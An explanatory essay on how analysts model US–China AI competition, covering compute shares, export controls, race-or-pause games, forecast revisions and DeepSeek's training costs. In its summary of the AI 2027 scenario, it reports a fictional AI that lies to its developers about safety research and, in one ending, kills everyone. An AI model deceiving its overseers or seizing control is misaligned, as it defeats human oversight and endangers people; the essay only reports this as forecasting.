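# Modelling US–China AI competition: which capabilities decide the race

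## What a model of the race has to specify

The United States and China are home to most of the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2022 the US government has restricted the sale of advanced computer chips to China, and officials in Washington often describe the relationship as a race. Analysts want to know who leads, by how much, and what could change the order. To answer, they build models: simplified accounts in which a few stated assumptions lead to an outcome. (The same word also names the AI systems themselves. DeepSeek's R1 is an AI model; an account of how the two countries compete is a model of the race.)

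Some of these models are stories, such as *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. It gives a timeline in which AI systems take over AI research by 2027. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures, one in which Washington tightens its chip controls and one in which it does not. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, competes with the Chinese companies it describes, so its scenarios are also advocacy.

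Other models are quantitative forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a defence of the 2027 scenario, estimates and projects each country's share of the world's AI chips. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the two economies as they adopt AI.

The remaining kind comes from game theory. Each country is a player who chooses between options such as racing and pausing, and the analyst asks which pairs of choices are stable, meaning that neither player would gain by switching alone. Recent examples are Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues. A reader can change one number in a game and see how the result changes, which is hard to do with a story. But a game leaves out nearly all the detail. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, assumes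 two identical players, while most of the argument about the United States and China is about how they differ.

Any model of the race has to specify five things: what counts as winning, which inputs produce progress, how those inputs combine, how much the follower gains from the leader's progress, and what each side is trying to do.

### The companies and the dates

The main American developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Their basic resource is compute, the processing power of the chips they use to train, test and run AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of about 1.7 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic,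 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges around these estimates are wide, with Google DeepMind's running from 1 million to 2.5 million.

The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and MiniMax. In China, Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the most advanced chips but depends on equipment from the United States and its allies.

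A handful of events recur in everything that follows.

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, restricted China's access to the chips behind frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. It tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the aim as keeping China from technology that would modernise its armed forces.
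- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, which cost less to use than similar American models and shook stock markets around the world.
- April 2025: *AI 2027* appeared.
- January 2026: Washington relaxed one part of the controls. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency moved certain chip exports to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.
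- July 2026: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached third place in a world ranking of models. By mid-September it stood ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.
- November 2026: a new US rule brought data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients under a licence requirement, wherever in the world they stand.

The January 2026 entry shows why forecasters can't count on export controls moving in one direction. The controls have been both tightened and loosened, so a model that assumes ever tighter or ever looser limits rests on a guess about politics.

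### What counts as winning

A model of the race has to specify the finish line. One tradition puts it at superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. In June 2024, *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead large enough to dominate the world. If superintelligence would give a country that kind of lead, reaching it even a few months before a rival could be extremely valuable.

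The China analyst Dan Wang, quoted in Sam Roggeveen's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* for the Lowy Institute, doubts that the race has a finish line. He argues that Chinese developers are not years behind, so they would probably reach superintelligence soon after the Americans, much as other states followed the United States to the atomic bomb. Roggeveen thinks the answer depends on the political circumstances. He says getting the bomb first mattered enormously during the Second World War, but finds it less clear that coming second mattered as much in the Cold War. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line, and lists four continuing contests: the most capable models, use at home, sales abroad, and political stability during the economic change. It ranks the first as the most important.

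The choice of what counts as winning can reverse a result. In one of Gan's examples, both countries agree to stop improving their AI, but the follower cheats from the first day while the leader stays paused for 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen level. It then has no one ahead to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace, so the leader restarts and still reaches the end of the scale first, in month 39.6. The cheating succeeded if a temporary lead is enough to do damage, but failed if only the end of the scale counts.

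### Which inputs, and what the chips are doing

The usual list of inputs is compute, researchers, algorithms, data and energy, but modellers shorten it in different ways. The AI Futures Project uses two inputs, compute and the algorithms that determine how much capability a developer gets out of it. Researchers then matter because they improve the algorithms, and energy matters because the chips need power.

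Even the count of chips is in dispute. The AI Futures Project estimates that about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI-suitable chips were in the United States in 2024 and 15 percent were in China, but *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* gives China the advantage in total AI computing resources. These claims are unlikely to both be true of the same hardware, so anyone using either should check what it includes.

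A country's compute share is also a poor measure of what one project can use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-supplied developers together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Likely users of the rest include cloud customers, recommendation systems and smaller developers.

A model of the race also has to specify how each developer divides its chips among training, experiments and inference. Training is the long computation that improves a model's answers by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Experiments are the trial runs that come before, often on small or discarded models, to test ideas that mostly fail. Inference is running the finished model to respond to customers. All three use the same chips, so a developer that serves a billion users has less left over for research.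 According to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development.

The training run that produces the released model is a small part of compute spending on research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

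| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

These estimates have wide error bars, and they measure spending in dollars, not calculations performed. They matter for the race because if most of the money goes to finding out what works, a follower who learns the answer from the leader could avoid much of that expense and put more of its budget into training. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea and Z.ai's does not, so Denain and Wu treat the evidence as inconclusive.

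Automated AI research will blur these categories. Running an AI system that designs and checks experiments is inference, so inference becomes an input to research.

### How the inputs combine

If capability depends on compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, a developer with a fifth of the chips and five times the efficiency matches its rival. But if every efficiency gain has to come from experiments that need chips, the developer with fewer chips also finds fewer improvements.

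Anthropic takes the latter position, describing algorithmic improvements as a multiplier of compute and not a substitute for it. That description alone does not support the position, because a multiplier works just as well for a side with few chips and clever methods. The position depends on the further claim that discovering these improvements itself takes a lot of compute, which could be measured.

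Gan's model shows how much one number can matter here. The pace of progress is

pace = research productivity × (research compute)^ε

where research productivity rises as the AI gets better, because AI helps with the research, and the exponent ε sets how strongly extra compute speeds things up. Gan assumes ε = ½. Four times the research compute then gives only twice the pace at a given level of AI. With ε = 1 it would give four times the pace, and an advantage in chips would count for much more. Gan assumes this value for illustration and does not estimate it.

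### Lag, gap and what the follower learns

People who say that China is "six months behind" are describing a lag, which is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference in ability between them on a given date, and it does not always change in step with the lag.

Two runners are on the same road, one a minute behind the other, and both run 200 metres a minute. The lag is one minute and the gap is 200 metres. The road then turns downhill, and each runner speeds up to 400 metres a minute on reaching the slope. The follower still passes every milestone one minute after the leader, but once both are on the slope, they are 400 metres apart. If the road had turned uphill instead, the gap would have shrunk and the lag would still have been one minute.

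Gan's numbers make this slope steep. The leader needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. By Gan's formula, a follower who stays exactly three months behind trails by only about 4 percent of the scale between those two points after the leader's first three months, and by about half of it when the leader finishes.

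Real followers also learn from the leader through published papers, rumours, hired researchers and open weights, which are the published parameters of a trained model that anyone can download, run and modify. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House official, compares a closed model to a restaurant meal and an open one to the recipe. The comparison is a little generous, because a developer can publish the weights and keep the training data and methods private. Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it takes on some of the stronger model's abilities. Companies throughout the industry use the technique, but Washington and Beijing disagree over whether Chinese developers have used it on American models without permission.

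Gan puts all this learning into one term. Each month the follower advances by its own research, a, plus a fraction δ of the capability gap G. If the leader stops dead, the follower draws level after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. This is longer than the original lag, because there is less and less to learn as the gap closes, and at the end only the follower's own research is left. One can also run the formula backwards. If a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, then learning from the leader supplied about 80 percent of its progress. For a four-month lag the figure is 94 percent, and for an eight-month lag 58 percent. None of these is a measurement. The lags and the 12 months are judgements that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, and the percentages follow from them. But the structure is useful, because it separates a follower that keeps up by copying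 from one that could go on to overtake.

### What each side is trying to do

Game-theoretic models need payoffs, so their designers have to state what each country wants. Roussel and colleagues let two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for everyone. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the advantage to the winner, the uncertainty about whether the technology is possible, and above all how much harm the states believe a loss of control would do. If they rate the harm low and are nearly level, both race. If they rate it high enough, both pause out of self-interest. In some intermediate cases, each would pause if it trusted the other to, and in others the leader pauses while the follower races. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern for two companies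 that choose their own speed, where only racing is possible when the risk is low, only restraint when it is high, and either in between. They suggest that this pattern might carry over to the two countries.

The payoffs in these games are hard to base on evidence. Gan sets the payoff for controlling the outcome at four times the payoff for surviving without control, and states that no evidence guides either number. Researchers can use these games to work out what would follow from a government's aims, but not to find out what those aims are.

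Models of the race also tend to assign both governments the same goal. Chan (2026), a specialist on Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can, but want AI as a tool for the wider economy. If he is right, a model in which both countries race to AGI misdescribes China's goal.

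### Three answers

Different choices here produce the three main views of the competition. The AI Futures Project argues that whoever first automates AI research on the larger stock of chips will pull away. This view depends most on automated research speeding up the leader faster than ideas and copied models can reach the follower. Those who expect low-cost development to offset a shortage of chips assume that better algorithms, whether found at home or learned from abroad, can substitute for compute at the frontier as well as some way behind it. Chan and Edelman think what matters most is how widely a country uses AI in its factories, offices and public services. This view holds only if models slightly behind the best are good enough for most of the work, and if the leader never gets so far ahead that the gap alone decides the outcome.

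## The view that automated research on more chips decides

In *AI 2027*, the fullest statement of this view, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell the story of two invented companies: OpenBrain, the leading American developer, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese one. They drew on trends, war games and experience at OpenAI, and offered the story as a forecast, not a recommendation. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later, so the plot moves faster than they expected on balance.

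### The plot of *AI 2027*

OpenBrain's managers train their models to be good at AI research before anything else. A model that speeds up research helps build its successor, which speeds up research further. The company hopes this will help it get ahead of both China and its American rivals.

AI 2027 measures the effect of automated research as a speed-up in algorithmic progress alone. At a speed-up of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as human researchers alone would make in a week and a half. It attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to adding chips, and automated researchers don't make chips arrive any sooner. So in June 2027 of the scenario, when the speed-up on algorithms is 10, overall progress runs at only about five times its normal pace.

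| Date in the story | OpenBrain's research speed-up | What its models can do |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Help engineers with well-defined coding tasks |
| January 2027 | 3 | Nearly match the best human research engineers |
| March 2027 | 4 | Write code better and faster than any human |
| June 2027 | 10 | Do most of the research, with some human direction |
| August 2027 | 25 | Dominate AI research at the company |
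| September 2027 | 50 | Outperform every human AI researcher |

DeepCent starts about six months behind. In mid-2026 the Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI research around it, and sends most new chips to a giant data centre beside a nuclear power station. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models, and by August DeepCent is only two months behind. (The AI Futures Project sums up the lag across the whole story as three to six months through 2028.)

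In AI 2027, DeepCent is losing even though it is only two months behind OpenBrain. AI speeds up DeepCent's algorithmic progress by a factor of 10, compared with 25 at OpenBrain, and DeepCent moves at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. At a speed-up of 25, two months of work is worth about four years of algorithmic progress by humans alone, which is how AI 2027 can describe the lag as small and the lead as decisive.

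OpenBrain's researchers then discover that their AI has been lying to them about safety research, and the story splits on whether the company presses on or falls back to a weaker model. In the AI Futures Project's summary of the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on, partly because China is so close, and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the US government combines the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers, who help to build a superintelligence that obeys its overseers. China also has a superintelligence by then, but a less capable one with less compute, and it settles for a share of resources in deep space. China loses in both endings, but American chips benefit the United States only in the ending where Americans control their AI.

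### From countries to projects

Many readers thought the story underrated China, given its engineers, power stations and companies such as DeepSeek. The AI Futures Project replied in *Why America Wins*, which starts from the project's count of advanced chips in 2024, with 75 percent in the United States, 15 percent in China and 10 percent elsewhere. The project expected those shares to hold through 2027, even with continued smuggling and growing Chinese production.

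Two further estimates support that expectation. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and the export controls raised the price of their compute by about 60 percent. If American companies pay what Chinese ones would have paid without the controls, China was adding roughly one unit of compute for every 6.4 that the Americans added. That would keep the ratio near 5 to 1 or widen it a little.

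The authors explain why a fivefold advantage in compute produces only a few months' lead, when one would expect a larger one. Models are trained by individual projects, each of which has only part of its country's compute. Google, probably the best-supplied American company, had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute when they wrote, and didn't use all of it for AI. OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. A government that gathered scattered chips into one project could therefore make up much of a national shortfall.

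The paper assumes that from 2026 China, which holds 15 percent of world compute, pools chips amounting to 10 percent in a single national effort. American compute stays scattered, but the leading company's share of world compute grows to between 15 and 20 percent, on the view that companies are more likely to concentrate their chips than to disperse them. The American advantage therefore falls from 5 to 1 in national compute to 1.5 or 2 to 1 between the largest projects.

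The first two rows below are the authors' own figures. The others change one assumption each.

| Assumption | US share of world compute | Chinese share of world compute | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole countries | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Leading projects, as the authors forecast | 15–20% | 10% | 1.5–2 to 1 |
| China pools half as much | 15–20% | 5% | 3–4 to 1 |
| The US pools half the world's compute | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 |
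| China pools nothing, and DeepSeek keeps 1% | 15–20% | 1% | 15–20 to 1 |
| China pools everything it has | 15–20% | 15% | 1–1.3 to 1 |

Halving China's pool doubles the American advantage. American pooling multiplies the advantage by 2.5 to 3.3 and brings it back to the full national ratio. In the story, US officials keep this option in reserve. They could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to give OpenBrain the data centres of its American rivals, which would raise its share from 20 to 50 percent.

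The American advantage depends most on whether China pools its chips. It falls from at least 15 to 1 with no pooling to near parity with complete pooling. Changes in the national totals matter much less. If China had 10 percent of the world's chips instead of 15, and still pooled two-thirds of them, the advantage would be between 2.3 and 3 to 1. Forecasters would probably learn less from counting chips by country than from studying whether Beijing can make rival companies hand theirs over, which has to be checked against what China has done.

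The authors call their assumptions conservative. They list poor enforcement of the export controls, near-complete pooling in China with very little in the United States, and quick pooling, and they say, correctly, that relaxing any of these widens the American lead. But a Chinese project with 10 of the country's 15 percent of world compute has pooled two-thirds of it, which is some way short of near-complete. In the story itself, China has a smaller national share, which falls from 12 percent to 10, and pools almost all of it. Both versions give the project 10 percent of world compute. Combining the larger national share with near-complete pooling would give it about as much compute as the American leader.

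A 2 to 1 advantage in compute is also not overwhelming. By Gan's formula for the pace of research, twice the compute makes research only about 1.4 times as fast at a given level of AI. Yet DeepCent, with half of OpenBrain's compute, moves at half its pace. Some of the difference comes from OpenBrain's better models, and some from the fact that automated researchers run on chips too, so a company short of chips has fewer researchers as well as fewer experiments. The view depends on this amplification, because with human researchers on both sides, a project advantage of 1.5 or 2 to 1 would be "modest", as the authors call it.

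### Home-made chips, power and talent

When the AI Futures Project wrote, Huawei's best chips were almost as good as Nvidia's H100, but Huawei made them on wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, that came from TSMC in Taiwan. Wafers made in China by SMIC had lower yields and gave worse performance. To catch up fully, China would need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and which only the Dutch company ASML has managed to make. The project expected China to produce significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if the US continued to enforce its export controls badly. Robust enforcement that also covered equipment and components could delay this to the late 2030s.

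People who hold this view accept that China can build power stations faster, but they argue that a developer needs power only for the chips it has. They think the United States can find enough power for its chips through 2028.

Both answers depend on when the crucial period for automated research comes, as the authors acknowledge. They place it in 2027 and 2028. If it comes in the 2030s instead, they agree that China will be in a strong position, because by then it could have both the chips and the electricity.

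It also depends on Taiwan. In the story, TSMC still makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips in 2027, and hawks in Beijing urge action against the island. A blockade would stop most new chips from reaching American data centres, though the chips already there would remain. The compute shares in *Why America Wins* don't account for a blockade.

The authors spend longest on talent. China has four times the American population and awards twice as many doctorates in science and engineering. Talented researchers can make up for missing chips by finding better algorithms. The authors grant, for the sake of argument, that China might end up with two to four times as much talent as America, but they still don't think it would be enough, for three reasons.

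Neither country can keep a large lead in algorithms, because companies read each other's papers, query each other's models and hire each other's staff. Where there is a difference, the paper judges that the Americans are probably ahead, and it credits DeepSeek's success partly to chips bought just before the controls took effect. The paper also argues that testing ideas takes compute. It estimates that even a thousandfold increase in the research workforce would speed progress up only 25 times, so a few times more talent would make little difference. As a sign that companies agree, it notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff.

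If ideas leak too fast for China to build a lead in algorithms, the United States can't build one either, because DeepCent soon gets the discoveries that OpenBrain's faster research produces. AI 2027 responds to this problem by having both governments tighten security during 2027, though it accepts that researchers would quit if conditions became too severe and that some leaks would continue. Better algorithms can widen an American lead only if leaks slow down as discoveries speed up.

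Enforcing the export controls would therefore cost little compared with the benefit the authors expect. The agency in charge had a budget of about $200 million, and they cite a think-tank proposal to improve enforcement for $57 million. With weak enforcement, they expect a slight American lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030. With strong enforcement, they expect a strong lead that lasts to 2035 and beyond. But they worry most about AI that its makers can't control, and would most like the two countries to stop racing and agree on rules.

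### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic makes a similar argument in its May 2026 paper, though not as a story. It claims that better algorithms come from experiments that need chips, and adds that models will take over more of the research and help build their own successors. An advantage in chips would then lead to an advantage in algorithms, and then to a lasting lead in AI.

Proponents of this view need to explain why Chinese models are still only months behind. Anthropic attributes this partly to excellent researchers at Chinese laboratories, and otherwise to smuggled chips, rented time in overseas data centres and the copying of American models through distillation. It expects the American lead to grow if Washington closes those routes. It cites an estimate that, with stronger restrictions on access to American compute, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute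 as China's AI sector.

In Anthropic's first scenario, Washington acts, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, with the lead growing. When an American lab releases a model that marks a sudden jump in ability, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Chinese companies find few foreign customers outside a small group of autocracies, and the United States has more leverage in talks with Beijing, including on AI safety.

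In the second scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or relaxes the rules. Chinese models stay a few months behind, and Beijing pushes them quickly into industry, government and the armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres around the world. They can spare older Chinese chips for export because American chips, whether licensed, smuggled or rented, meet demand in China.

In the second scenario, the United States loses ground even though China's models are still slightly worse. Anthropic treats having the most capable models as most important, but it accepts that a country that adopts slightly weaker AI faster could gain advantages that outweigh the difference. This concedes much to the view that adoption across the economy decides the race.

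Anthropic's boldest claim in the paper is that it may be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it doesn't show how it reached that figure. It puts the present lead at several months at least, so the lead would have to double or more. The claim holds only if the smuggling, renting and copying explain most of why China is so close behind. If Chinese researchers would have found most of the same methods anyway, closing those routes would extend the lead by much less.

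In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the American compute advantage at roughly 16 to 1 and the lag still at about six months. The AI Futures Project had estimated an advantage of 5 to 1 for 2024. The two figures may not count the same hardware, but if the advantage has grown anything like that much, chips alone don't determine the lag. Anthropic can answer that the open routes keep the lag short, though this is hard to test while those routes stay open. 80,000 Hours agrees that China couldn't keep up without American help.

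Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer because it competes with the Chinese companies. It asks Washington to limit their access to chips, act against their distillation of American models, and promote American AI abroad. The first two measures would hold its rivals back, and the third would help sell its products. This interest is a reason to want to see how the estimate of 12 to 24 months was calculated, but not a reason to reject the argument about compute, which the AI Futures Project also makes although it doesn't sell models.

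### What the lead is for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since argued in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that democracies can slow their AI development for safety only by as much as they lead. If they slow down by more, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them, so he wants the lead to be as large as possible. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes the essay in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer. Without a figure, a government can keep widening the lead and never use any of it to slow down for safety.

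Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made most of this argument before either *AI 2027* or Anthropic's paper. In *Situational Awareness*, his essay series of June 2024, he argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, and that AI systems doing AI research could then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He wanted American laboratories to guard their secrets far better, because a rival who stole them at that point would gain the whole decade's progress. Like Amodei, he thought a comfortable lead would leave time to make the technology safe.

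A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum graded the essay's major predictions in *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026). Three were on track, one was clearly wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade, and the contributor thinks people have given too little attention to what this error means for the essay's geopolitical argument. A lead is worth less when a rival can download a model not far behind the best.

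### How the forecasts have held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on its own measurable predictions had run at about 65 percent of the pace in its scenario. A plain average of the fifteen predictions gave 75 percent, but the project preferred the lower figure because seven of them concerned compute, which had mostly grown on schedule. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. Scores on a well-known coding test had risen more slowly than predicted.

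The research speed-up, which the whole plot depends on, was well behind the forecast. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that most of the shortfall arose because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, so a low score didn't mean that the help had stopped growing.

In the story, other companies trail OpenBrain by three to nine months, but by early 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that the best American company led the next by only zero to two months. Automated research was still weak at that point, so this doesn't refute the forecast that the leader will pull away. Still, using AI in its own research had not yet given the leader a clear lead, even over other American companies.

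A slower pace also shifts the balance between the countries. At 65 percent of the story's speed, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in training compute and staff, the graders moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. That is close to the decade in which they say China's position becomes strong.

The forecasts soon began to shift back toward earlier dates. The team's main milestone is the automated coder, meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, thought events were moving at 70 to 90 percent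 of the story's pace.

They also published a simple calculation that shows how such dates arise. It assumes that AI makes coding twice as fast today and that an automated coder would make it 20 times as fast. The gain over unaided work then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. Kokotajlo thought each doubling took about five months, which would put the automated coder 21 months away, in May 2028. With a doubling time of ten months, the date would be early 2030. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a growth rate that the team estimated partly from surveys of Anthropic employees.

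In the fuller model that Lifland and colleagues use for their actual forecasts, Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. These dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. Although the three share a model and a body of evidence, their medians span more than two years. Kokotajlo's date falls inside the window in which *Why America Wins* expects American chips to count most, but Lifland's falls outside it.

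The largest revision then came from METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, which spent 11 weeks studying research inside Anthropic. Scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

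Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, turned this into a figure they could compare with the scenario in *AI 2027*. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If 80 percent of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, they calculated, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it was. By that measure, reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

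All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

A forecast revised this much because of one report depends on that report being sound, and outsiders can check only part of it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads the published version as showing that Anthropic has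 already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and hadn't seen the unredacted report. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and warns that small changes in a growth rate can change such dates greatly.

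METR's evidence supports the first half of the view, that AI can speed up AI development. But it comes from one American company and can't show whether Chinese developers will fall further behind as a result. If the new dates are right, the decisive period falls in the years when the AI Futures Project expects American chips to matter most. But Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. They want the whole industry to pause while the two governments negotiate.

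## The view that low-cost development offsets a shortage of chips

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading American developers with far fewer chips. Some analysts take this as a sign that good engineering can make up for much of the chip shortage. If they are right, a model of the race that counts only chips overstates the American advantage.

The best example for people who hold this view is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI, a company of about 300 people, released in July 2026. Early assessments put the model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A week before the release, the hardware research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs were too short of compute to truly reach the frontier. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports how Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, responded to the release. She thinks export controls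 and the huge American spending on data centres both rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability. She argues that a small lab with taste can reduce the compute needed to make a frontier model, even if it can't afford to run that model for customers.

Taste here means judgement about which ideas are worth testing. Most research compute goes on work other than the final training run, so a team that chooses its experiments well can save a lot of it. A shortage of chips also forces engineers to find methods that use less compute, because they cannot get past a problem by adding more chips, as a team with plenty often can.

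Labs that publish their methods also share the cost of research, because each pays for only some of the experiments it learns from. Moonshot released K3's weights together with low-level code for running the model on chips, a library for moving data between chips and tools for running AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). K3 itself uses multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving technique that DeepSeek published in 2024. This sharing gives Chinese companies part of the benefit of pooling their chips without Beijing having to merge the companies, though it doesn't help a company that needs a very large cluster for one training run.

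### Efficiency as a multiplier

The simplest way to put this into a model of the race is to multiply:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 20. They start with the same methods, and then the follower finds a way to get twice as much out of each chip.

| Stage | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Follower as a share of leader |
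|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the old methods | 100 × 1 = 100 | 20 × 1 = 20 | 20% |
| Only the follower uses the new methods | 100 × 1 = 100 | 20 × 2 = 40 | 40% |
| Both use the new methods | 100 × 2 = 200 | 20 × 2 = 40 | 20% |

The follower has 40 percent of the leader's effective compute until the leader adopts the same methods, when the ratio returns to 5 to 1. To catch up and stay level, the follower would have to remain five times as efficient as the leader, or 16 times if the American advantage is as large as 80,000 Hours estimates.

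A follower could keep some of the benefit by making new discoveries before the leader has adopted the old ones. If the follower doubles its efficiency once a year and the leader needs three months to adopt each improvement, the follower has 40 percent of the leader's effective compute for three months of the year and 20 percent for the other nine, an average of 25 percent. Chinese labs shorten that delay when they publish their work. Engineers at OpenAI can read Moonshot's code, while the leading American labs keep many of their methods secret. Some savings are harder for the leader to use, though, such as software that works around slow connections between restricted chips, which is of little use to a lab that can buy fast ones.

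Finding the improvements also takes compute, which is Anthropic's main reply to this view. In Gan's formula for the pace of research, with his assumed exponent of ½ on compute, a follower with a fifth of the leader's research compute moves at about 45 percent of the leader's pace if its researchers are equally productive. To keep up, they would have to be 2.2 times as productive, or five times as productive if the exponent were 1. An exceptional team might manage 2.2, but five is much harder to believe, so the argument about taste depends heavily on the exponent, which nobody has established precisely.

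Efficiency doesn't make a large stock of chips less useful either. The Korea Times' *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (2026) recounts that technology companies spent even more on compute after R1 shook stock markets in January 2025. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When a resource is used more efficiently, people find more uses for it and may consume more of it overall. In the table, the shared discovery adds 100 units to the leader's effective compute and only 20 to the follower's.

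### What DeepSeek's $6 million paid for

R1 owed much of its fame to reports that it had cost about $6 million. The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1. It covered one training run, which took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, for a total of $5.576 million. DeepSeek said this left out earlier research and experiments, and it also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips. In a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of the further training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000.

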